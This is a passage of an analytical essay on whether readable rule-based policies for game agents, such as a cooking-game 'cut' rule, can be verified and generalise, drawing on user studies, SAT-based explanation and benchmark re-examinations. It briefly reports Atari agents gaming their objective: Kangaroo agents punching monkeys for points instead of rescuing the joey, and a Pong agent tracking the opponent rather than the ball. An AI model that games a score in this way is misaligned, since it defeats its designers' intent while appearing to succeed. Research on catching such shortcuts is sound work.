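Marques-Silva points out in a survey that a problem that is hard in general may still be easy in most real cases. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver, a program for solving satisfiability problems, to explain 360 decision lists learned from 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. On a laptop, the solver found every explanation for every input within the half-hour limit per list. The hardness results are therefore evidence against relying on inspection, or checking rules by reading them without such a tool, but they don't show that decision lists are impossible to explain.

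### How common is negative overlap?

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured negative overlap in rules from two existing programs, Orange and Boomer. They took every pair of rules with different outputs and checked whether any possible input satisfies both. On average, about 50 per cent of these pairs overlapped in Orange's rules and 99 per cent in Boomer's. The averages exclude runs that hit a one-hour time limit.

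These figures count a pair of rules even if only one conceivable input satisfies both, so they don't mean that rules conflict on half of all real inputs. Short rules overlap especially easily, since a rule about age and a rule about weight can almost always apply to the same person. Siala and colleagues excluded contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both 17 and more than 30, but their automatic procedure did not exclude unrealistic combinations of different features.

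Boomer's result follows from its design, which adds up the votes of many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. The action selector does something similar on a small scale. The edge (potato, in, player) supports slicing, dicing and chopping at once.

Siala and colleagues prove when a rule's conditions can be taken as an explanation of its output. When a rule applies, its conditions guarantee the output if no rule with a different output can apply at the same time. If, in addition, none of the conditions is redundant, they form an abductive explanation. The proof covers rules whose conditions each fix a feature to one value.

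This standard is hard to meet. In the kitchen example, the designers could delete the redundant condition from the "cut" rule and let the "cook" rule apply only to potatoes that are already cut. This would remove the overlap, but neither rule would then cover an uncut potato that only needs frying. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method for learning unordered rules that guarantees both an output for every input and no negative overlap.

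### Would fewer rules solve the problem?

Rudin would probably reply that designers should keep rules few and short. This is a good answer to the hardness proofs, which concern lists of unlimited length. To explain an output of the third rule in Rudin's list for predicting arrests, a person only has to consider the two rules before it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's choice of test cases supports the point. They left out methods that produce very sparse lists, including some from Rudin's group, partly because lists with only "a couple of rules" were of no interest for their work.

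Sparse models can still be redundant. The tic-tac-toe tree, for example, comes from a paper on optimal sparse trees that Rudin co-wrote. Marques-Silva argues that if redundancy were acceptable in small trees, a list of all the features could count as an explanation too. That argument goes too far, because five conditions are still few enough to read, and they do guarantee the prediction. But the redundancy matters when a reader asks what would happen if one condition changed, because someone who believes all five are necessary will often get the answer wrong.

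The "cut" rule is already short, but it presents a vote as a list of prerequisites and includes some edges because they often accompany cutting. If the game only offers cuts that are possible, a rule with just the "needs" edge would make the same choices whenever the graph is accurate and something needs cutting. It would also state the actual reason for the cut.

### Lessons from expert systems

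MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using rules written by human specialists, and could answer "why?" by displaying those rules. William Clancey tried to use them for teaching, and in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) he describes what they lack. One rule advises against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, for example if an infection is life-threatening.

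Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could have a purpose the rule did not state. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. A reader could at least ask the experts who wrote MYCIN's rules, but the "cut" rule came from counting edges, so it has no author to ask.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz challenged another supposed advantage of rules, that people can add, remove or understand each one separately. They agreed that this assumption is reasonable when rules express certainties. When rules only provide evidence for a conclusion, a person can still edit them one at a time, but the effect of each rule usually depends on the others.

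The edges in the "cut" rule provide evidence in this sense, and adding one can change the effect of the rest. Suppose a lower threshold adds (object, is, raw) to the rule, because the teacher usually cuts food before cooking it. The player holds a fried potato that needs slicing and a raw carrot that belongs to the recipe but needs no cutting. Under the original rule, "slice potato" scores 4 and "slice carrot" scores 3. With the new edge, both score 4. With one more edge that favours the carrot, the agent would cut the carrot and lose the game, because the other edges would outweigh the "needs" edge even though it is still in the rule.

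## Can people find mistakes in rules by reading them?

A badly mined "cut" rule could make the agent cut a carrot when it should slice a potato. Anyone can read the list of edges, but somebody would still have to notice the mistake. That is harder than predicting what the agent will do in a given kitchen, because the reader has to think of a kitchen in which the rule fails. Mu and colleagues argue that their selector is not hard to verify, but they did not ask anyone to try verifying it.

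Other researchers have tested people on similar tasks with other kinds of readable rules and models. People are fairly good at predicting what a short rule will do, but much less reliable at noticing that a rule is faulty.

### Judging a robot's instructions

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for stating what must be true and when. For example, an STL specification might require a robot to stay out of an area for the first 20 seconds and eventually reach a charging station. Many researchers call these specifications interpretable because every symbol has a precise meaning that translates directly into English.

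*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this belief by giving 62 adults specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plans that meet it lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

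Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants also tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan wins. This kind of error is dangerous in a safety check because it lets faulty specifications through.

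Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. They were surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones by only about 0.09 standard deviations. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the field that studies such specifications, scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result.

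Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25. Three cited social science research in support, and no paper had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly states that the advantage of decision-tree policies for human readers remained unclear because of a lack of experiments.

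### Does working through examples help?

In a follow-up experiment in *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a teaching method in which students do exercises instead of only reading. They recruited 55 people for a simpler game, in which an agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

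A control group only read the specifications. The other participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For some of them, the software rejected any path that broke the specification, while the rest got no feedback.

The control group scored 62 per cent, the group without feedback 66 per cent and the group with feedback 67 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, but drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The overall average was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, excluding eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud version.

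The exercise may have failed because winning paths are weak evidence. A specification is faulty if even one path that obeys it loses, so three winning paths don't prove that it is sound. When a specification was faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the constraints but looked at the wrong examples. One participant took a better approach and wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal'". This person looked for a way to get caught and, if there was none, checked whether the robot could still run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

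The affirmation bias did not recur in this experiment, because people were about equally accurate on valid and faulty specifications. But Siu and colleagues point to signs of the same bias in two earlier studies of other formal languages, so it is probably real, though not universal. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. People were very slightly surer of their correct answers in the first study, with no significant difference in the follow-up.

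The rise from 45 to 65 per cent looks like progress, but the two averages come from different tests.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |

If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, people would have known about 18 per cent of the answers in the first study and 30 per cent in the second. The comparison is still rough, because the second study used longer specifications and excluded people who gave up. The first study also gave no credit to participants who saw that a specification was faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault.

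### Checking a path and checking a choice

STL specifications are hard to check because they constrain a whole path. Suppose a red player stands in row 2 of the grid, making rows 1 to 3 dangerous nearby, and a specification requires the agent to stay above row 3 for the first 20 steps and reach the goal within 30. This allows the agent to wander for 20 steps, walk up to the red player and only then head for the goal. A reader who pictures a sensible agent going straight to the goal will miss this and approve the specification. If the agent can move in four directions or stand still, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves, nearly a billion trillion, so the reader has to find the bad ones by reasoning about the constraints.

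People do better when they only have to check one sequence of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers judged whether a given sequence satisfied a temporal logic formula. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, though they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. In another study that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a formal specifications course got 89 per cent of questions right on recognising symbols, 79 per cent on logical implications and 63 per cent on incomplete operations. So trained readers can know the symbols well and still misjudge what a combination of them allows.

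The "cut" rule should be much easier to check than an STL specification. It concerns a single choice, and each candidate action has four supporting edges that can be present or absent, which gives only 16 possible patterns. People would therefore probably do better with this rule than the poor results for STL suggest. But the advantage shrinks if the reader wants to know whether the agent will finish the meal. Every action changes the graph, so the reader would have to follow a long sequence of choices made by several rules and the action pruner.

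### What readers do well

The evidence for readable rules is strongest when people have to predict an output. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an online study in which 231 people predicted what an agent would do. People who saw the agent's policy as a decision tree got significantly more predictions right than people who read either of two prose descriptions. Yet participants rated one of the prose descriptions as more useful than the tree. As with STL, people preferred text even though it did not help them perform better, so their preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. Participants with more computer science experience were more likely to prefer trees and programs.

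Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which features of rules make them hard to use. They wrote sets of rules about the food and medicine that suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants spices when it is calm. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation.

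Adding new concepts slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds. A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules added a few seconds at most. Surprisingly, people were slower when a new concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out each time. That could matter for the mined "cut" rule, because the reader must first learn what "object" and "verb_passive" stand for. The filled-in version about a potato may well be quicker to read.

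None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, even though the longest sets had ten lines. This result favours rules, but Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of their 900 recruits, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Length and nesting had no significant effect on accuracy in the two STL studies either. All three studies used fairly short rules, so they don't show that a person could cope with hundreds.

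People made significantly more errors when asked whether a change would alter the answer than when asked to predict a recommendation. A reader looking for faults has to ask this harder kind of question repeatedly.

Lage and colleagues also review earlier experiments with favourable results. In one, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a set of independent rules than from an ordered list. In another, on credit scoring, people were more accurate with decision tables than with other types of classifier. The layout of rules can therefore affect how well people perform, although it did not for STL.

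Newer studies of game-playing agents also test prediction. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning worked out which action a decision tree would choose in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The experimenters measured how long people took and how often their answers matched the tree's. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) set a similar task and also asked participants to watch clips of the original agent and its readable copy, then rate how much they trusted each.

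People can get a perfect score on such a task by following the tree, without being able to judge whether its rules are good. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues trained for Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games. A participant could correctly predict every action of a tree that copied this network without considering whether the agent played well. The trees also use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A person can compare such a number with a threshold, but needs to know what it represents to tell whether the comparison makes sense.

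### When seeing the model makes mistakes harder to spot

Showing people how a model works can even make them worse at correcting its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. This model resembles the action selector, which also adds up points, although it was not a set of rules. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted prices.

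People who saw the weights of a model with two features were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, even though most people would have made better estimates by doing so.

The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The exception was an experiment in which participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

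The weights probably gave people too much information to take in, so they overlooked the odd apartment. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and for them seeing the weights no longer did any harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the three-bathroom case themselves by looking at the weights and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. They don't conclude that designers should hide their models. Transparency helped experts who were looking for a weak point, but not lay people who were trying to price an apartment. The same may be true of the "cut" rule. A developer who tries to break it could find the ties and missing edges, while a user who watches the agent cook might see four sensible reasons and look no further.

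The warning message also suggests a use for low winning scores, which the selector currently ignores. The program could alert the user whenever the winning score is low, so nobody would have to find the problem by reading a list of edges.

### Language models as readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as readers instead. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) describes one such test. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in plain English. A second copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, so that the first cannot dictate the code. The program counts as interpretable if the best of five rebuilt versions behaves like the original.

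Bashir and colleagues applied the test to 20 computer-generated programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94 per cent of situations, compared with 73 per cent for a different program picked at random from the same set. When they padded the programs with useless lines, agreement fell to 87 per cent, and with more padding it fell to 73 per cent, no better than a randomly picked program.

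These results show that the test can detect clutter, so it is an easy way to compare two versions of a program. A high score means that a capable reader could recover the program's behaviour from the text, but not necessarily that the intended human readers could. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. The score also depends on which model is used. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and if one ignored all the padding, the cluttered programs would get top scores even though people would find them no easier to read.

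The test also doesn't show whether a program is good or faulty. If the "cut" rule wrongly favoured dicing, an accurate explanation would lead to a rebuilt rule with the same fault and a perfect score.

Explanations from a language model can themselves contain errors. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, trained a short program to schedule jobs on factory machines. It gives priority to the jobs with the most work remaining if:

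1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available, while JD and ST measure how unequal the remaining jobs and operations are in length. LD stands for "machine load balance", with this definition:

LD = (largest load − smallest load) / largest load

ChatGPT-4.1 summarised the condition as applying when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". That fits JD and ST, which have negative weights, but not LD. LD is 0 when all machines have equal loads and rises as the loads become less equal. With loads of 10 and 2, it is 0.8, which adds about 0.63 to the total and makes the condition more likely to hold. A human reader could easily make the same mistake, because the name suggests the opposite of what the formula measures.

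Hu and colleagues propose an automatic check that an explanation mentions only concepts from the program and gets the sign of each weight right. They leave testing the program on human readers to future work. Their prompt asked the model to explain the policy, not to find faults in it. Researchers could test whether a language model can review rules by planting known faults in some of them, then counting how many faults the model finds and how many sound rules it wrongly rejects. The same experiment with people and the "cut" rule would test Mu and colleagues' claim directly.

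## What does a correct rule show about unseen environments?

According to Mu and colleagues, a developer who reads the "cut" rule and finds no fault in it knows that the agent will "certainly" make the correct cut in kitchens it has never visited. The rule does support a proof that covers more kitchens than anyone could test, but the proof only holds under certain conditions. Correct cuts are also only part of the game, and on test games the agent collects about half of the available points in two of the four difficulty levels.

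### What reading the rule proves

Take any graph s for which the action pruner has output "cut". The rule has four edges, so no candidate action a can score more than 4:

score(a) = |s ∩ SE(a)| ≤ |SE(a)| = 4

If the graph contains all four supporting edges of one candidate, that candidate gets the maximum score of 4. If every rival lacks at least one of its own supporting edges, each rival scores 3 or less, so the selector must return the candidate with all four.

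This shows which action wins. To know that the winner is correct, the reader also has to know that the correct cut has all four edges and that no wrong cut does. In the cooking games, this follows from what the edges mean, since every wrong cut lacks at least the matching "needs" edge. If two cuts tie at 4, the recipe requires both, so either choice is correct.

The proof holds for any number of rooms, any length of recipe and any vegetable, including a recipe with 50 ingredients or a turnip that never appeared in the recordings. Test games can't provide this assurance, because an agent that fails one game in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of winning 20 in a row.

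### What the proof assumes

Reading the rule establishes that the agent makes the correct cut if certain premises hold, but not that they do hold. Each of them could fail in a new kitchen, as these invented examples show.

| Premise | A kitchen in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The action pruner outputs "cut" when a cut is due | The network outputs "prepare" while the potato is still whole |
| The edges are true and complete | The graph lacks the edge (potato, needs, sliced) |
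| The game offers the correct cut | The knife is in another room, so the agent has no "cut" actions to choose from |
| Words keep their meanings | "Uncut" also describes frozen food that has to thaw first |
| The conventions of the task stay the same | The recipe requires the potato to be boiled before it is sliced |

A reader who concludes that the agent will finish the meal must also assume that correct cuts are enough, which is false in these games.

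The importance of the premises about words and conventions depends on what "unseen" means. Adhikari and colleagues gave each game its own recipe and map, but all the games share the same theme and vocabulary. They use "generalisation" to mean playing related games within one difficulty level, and mention training on cooking games and testing on another genre only as a possible next step. The words and conventions therefore stay the same in Mu and colleagues' test games, which came from the same generator. They might differ in a kitchen that someone else designed, and reading the rule would not show whether they did.

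The proof also applies only to the rule the reader has seen. Mu and colleagues print the "cut" rule for level 1. The miner works from recordings, so it may find different edges in level 4, where the agent walks between rooms and handles three ingredients. A reader who wants the same assurance for level 4 has to check that level's "cut" rule.

### The scores

Mu and colleagues report these normalized scores, in per cent. The teacher is the neural agent whose play supplied the recordings.

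| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, training games | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Two-step policy, training games | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65.5 |
| Two-step policy, test games | 100 | 100 | 51.7 | 49.7 |

On levels 1 and 2, the two-step policy finished every test game, while the teacher agent it learned from scored only 83.8 and 68 on the same games. This is the result one would hope for if the rules capture something general.

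In level 3 this advantage almost disappears: the teacher scored 50% on the test games and the two-step policy 51.7%. With 20 test games worth three points each, the difference is about one point out of 60. The recipes require no cutting, so the "cut" rule can't help here, and verifying it wouldn't explain why the agent misses nearly half the points.

At level 4, by contrast, most of the shortfall arose when the two-step policy copied the teacher. The policy scored 65.5 on its own training games, 34.5 points below the teacher's 100, and it scored another 15.8 points lower in new kitchens.

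Mu and colleagues don't say which step fails in levels 3 and 4, but it may be movement between rooms. The policy is perfect on the two levels with a single room and does badly on the two with several, and every test game has a new map. Reaching a distant ingredient requires following a chain of edges from room to room, whereas the mined rules check only single edges that involve the words in the action. It is hard to see how the policy could have scored 100 on the training maps of level 3 if such a rule chose the direction. That makes it somewhat more likely that the neural network chose the direction and learned routes through the 20 training maps that did not work on new ones. A few wrong turns can lower the score if moves are limited, as in Adhikari and colleagues' experiments, which ended each game after 50 moves.

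Other explanations also fit, especially in level 4. The agent might take the wrong food or try to prepare the meal before all three ingredients are ready, and small errors by the pruner could add up over a long game. Tallying the first wrong action in each failed game would show which step most often goes wrong first.

In their section on generalisation, Mu and colleagues write that the agent does "pretty well" on unseen games at all levels. But when they test the agent with corrupted graphs, they use the training games because the test performance of both agents was "not good enough". The second description of these results is more accurate for levels 3 and 4.

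### Replacing the rules with a network

The best evidence for the rules comes from an experiment in which Mu and colleagues replaced the action selector with a second graph neural network. In level 1, this all-neural policy still scored 100 on the training games, but the test score fell from 100 to 70. The researchers conclude that the network overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training games, while the rules captured the real basis for the decisions.

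The policy would score 70 if it finished 12 games and ruined the other 8 with a wrong cut. Each level 1 game is worth four points, and a player who collects the ingredient but cuts it wrongly keeps one of them. The total would be 12 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 56 points out of 80, or 70 per cent. Mu and colleagues don't report how the games ended, so this split is only a guess.

This is plausible because the network had few examples to learn from. The 20 training games have one ingredient each, so their recipes contain at most 20 combinations of food and cut. If carrots were always sliced in the training recipes, a network could learn to slice carrots regardless of the recipe. The rule can't make this mistake, because its placeholders apply to all foods and cuts alike.

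The rule therefore differs from the network in at least three ways: people can read it, it uses only four edges per candidate, and it ignores the names of foods. The experiment changed all of these at once. To separate them, researchers could train a small network that receives only the same four yes-or-no facts about each candidate. It would have 16 possible inputs to learn and would not see whether a food was a carrot or a potato. If it also scored 100, the choice of inputs would explain the result, not the readable form. Mu and colleagues did not run this test.

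More training games can also make up for the lack of rules. Adhikari and colleagues trained a purely neural agent on true graphs, first with 20 games per level and then with 100. These are its test scores:

| Training games | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.8 | 53.0 | 33.3 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 68.3 | 37.3 |

With 100 games, the neural agent matched the two-step policy's perfect score in level 1 and clearly beat its 51.7 in level 3. A version whose graph network was pretrained on other cooking games reached 53.6 in level 4, slightly above the two-step policy's 49.7. The two-step policy had only 20 games per level, so its rules seem to have greatly reduced the amount of data it needed. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules will work in new environments.

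### Do rules generalise because they are rules?

Other researchers have made stronger claims for policies written as short programs. Verma and colleagues reported in 2018 and 2019 that such programs could drive a simulated car on race tracks where neural networks crashed. Inala and colleagues (2020) reported a similar advantage in a parking task, and Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reported one for a robot in a grid. In all three cases, the test environments differed systematically from the training environments, which is a harder test than playing new games from the same generator.

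Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined these comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the programs had advantages besides being programs, and trained new neural networks to test this.

**Racing.** On the tracks where they had trained, Verma and colleagues' networks were faster than the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues guessed that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To slow the networks down, they changed one number, β, in the reward:

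reward = β·v·cos θ − v·|sin θ| − v·|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. All three terms contain v, so the formula can also be written as:

reward = v · (β·cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

When the car points straight along the track, the bracket is β − |d|. With the original β of 1, driving faster increases the reward as long as the car is less than 1 unit from the centre. When β is 0.5, the car must be within half a unit, and beyond that a fast car is penalised more than a slow one. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. For the cautious networks on new tracks, the times include only those that finished.

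| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks could handle new tracks, but many training runs failed. Only 13 of 30 runs learned to complete G-Track-1, and of those 13 networks, ten also finished G-Track-2 and nine finished E-Road. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 runs learned to complete the track, and all four networks finished both of their new tracks. Since a developer can discard the failed runs, this is good evidence that networks can generalise here, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably, particularly as all three of Verma and colleagues' programs finished every new track.

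Speed may not be the whole explanation either. On G-Track-1, the program was only seven seconds slower than the networks that later crashed, while the cautious networks were 23 seconds slower. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that if the search had found faster programs, those would also have failed on new tracks, but they did not test this.

**Grid worlds.** In Karel, a robot moves through a grid to do tasks such as climbing stairs, escaping from a maze or picking up markers. Trivedi and colleagues trained policies on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. Their programs could check only the cells next to the robot, while one comparison network received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus its last action. It needed the last action because the adjacent cells can look the same in different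 situations, such as going up a staircase and coming down it. Each entry gives the average score on the small grids and then on the large ones, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Network, nearby cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
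| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

With the narrow view, the network was perfect on four of the five tasks at both sizes, and on two of them it did much better than the programs. A robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. But the narrow view was not enough by itself. Trivedi and colleagues had also tried a more complex network with memory and the same view, and it did badly on most of the large grids.

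Harvester is the exception, because no policy generalized to the large grid. The programs' score there fell to zero, and on TopOff it fell by about three quarters, so writing a policy as a program did not guarantee that it would generalize.

In a parking task, an agent has to drive out of a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions. Only two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 positions in both training and the test. Six of the 15 networks did so in training, but none did in the test. On average, though, the networks solved slightly more of the test positions, 18 per cent compared with 16 for the programs. The number of perfect policies matters more to anyone who wants an agent that will "certainly" succeed, and by that measure the programs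 did better.

Rajabpour and colleagues still believe programs have an advantage on tasks that need structures networks struggle to learn, such as a queue of places to visit. To test this, they designed a maze with few walls to follow. A language model wrote a program that uses breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program solved mazes of every size they tried, while a network with a memory scored about 0.1 out of 1.

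This comparison has the same flaw they found in the older ones. They describe the task as one in which the agent senses only the cells around it, but the printed program looks up the position of every wall and of the goal, so it may have won because it had a map. Breadth-first search is mathematically guaranteed to find a path if one exists, which a trained network is not, but that guarantee holds only if the map is correct.

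These experiments suggest that a policy generalises when it relies on facts that stay relevant in the new environment. Short rules help because they can use only a few facts. A designer can often give a network the same advantage by restricting its inputs, although training it may take many attempts.

### Pong: a fault that people found by reading

Reading a policy can still reveal problems that don't show up in test scores. The best example is a discovery about Pong that *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) made with a readable agent. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agent receives a list of objects with their positions, and relations such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network first learns to play from these inputs, and an algorithm then copies its behaviour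 into a decision tree.

The agent's average score was 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player. But Delfosse and colleagues found that the tree chose moves by comparing the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's paddle, and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. In a sample of 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be more reliable to track than the ball itself.

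To confirm the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of the readable agent and of ordinary neural agents dropped to the level of random play. Nobody had noticed this problem in the neural agents before. Saliency maps, the usual explanations, had hidden it by marking the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays for the right reasons. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs. This agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent.

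This is strong evidence that readable policies are worth having, because reading one agent exposed a fault in a whole class of unreadable ones and pointed to a simple repair. But the conditions were favourable, since the tree used words like "enemy" and "ball". Anyone who knows Pong expects a player to watch the ball, so its absence stood out. Reading the tree also only raised a suspicion, and Delfosse and colleagues still had to study how the opponent moves and change the game to show that the agent depended on the opponent.

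Finding a fault is also easier than what Mu and colleagues claim to do. A reader can find a fault by noticing one suspicious comparison, but to be certain that an agent will work in new environments, the reader has to rule out every fault and know every premise. The Pong tree supports a valid proof that if the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball, an agent that stays level with the paddle will meet the ball. The agent still failed as soon as the opponent's paddle was no longer level with the ball. That premise appears nowhere in the tree, just as the "cut" rule doesn't include the requirement that the pruner choose the right moment to cut.

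A rule can also be correct by the wrong standard. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on the score tended to stay there and punch. Their rules were good at collecting points, so someone who checked only the score would have approved them.

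### Readable agents in altered Atari games

The Pong discovery led to a much larger test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues made more than 200 variations of Atari games by changing values in the console's memory. Most variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. Agents trained on the original games then played the altered ones without further training.

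In one variation of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Five of the six types of neural agent went from winning to losing heavily. A standard DQN agent's score, for example, fell from 19 to −15. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One variation stops all the cars, leaving nothing to avoid, yet the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0.

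About 130 people also played one of 15 games each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. Blüml and colleagues chose these variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results show that the agents' failures are real but don't measure how common such failures are.

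Across a wider set of variations, the agents with readable decision trees had the smallest overall drop in performance of any type of agent, about 20 per cent, and they lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Changes of colour hardly affected them, because they receive a list of objects rather than an image. But most changes to the gameplay caused large losses, even when the changes made the game easier.

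One neural agent, IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network, was also fairly robust. Its score only dropped from 9 to 6 against the motionless Pong opponent and rose slightly on Freeway when the cars stopped, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. A readable policy and a better network both helped, but neither solved the problem.

Mu and colleagues' test games contain no changes of this kind. A comparable change would be a level 1 kitchen in which the potato is already sliced. A person would skip the cutting. The "cut" rule would need no correction, because there is nothing to cut, but the action pruner would have to leave out a step that came before every finished meal in its training games. Reading the "cut" rule would not show whether the pruner can do this.

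## What stays unexplained when a neural network decides which rules apply?

The action pruner determines when the agent stops cutting and starts cooking, and no rule governs that switch. The pruner learned from labels such as "cut" and "cook", which came without reasons. Mu and colleagues call interpretability "the job of the rule-based action selector", but the selector starts only after the pruner has output an action type, so its rules can't explain that output.

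### Why slice, and why now?

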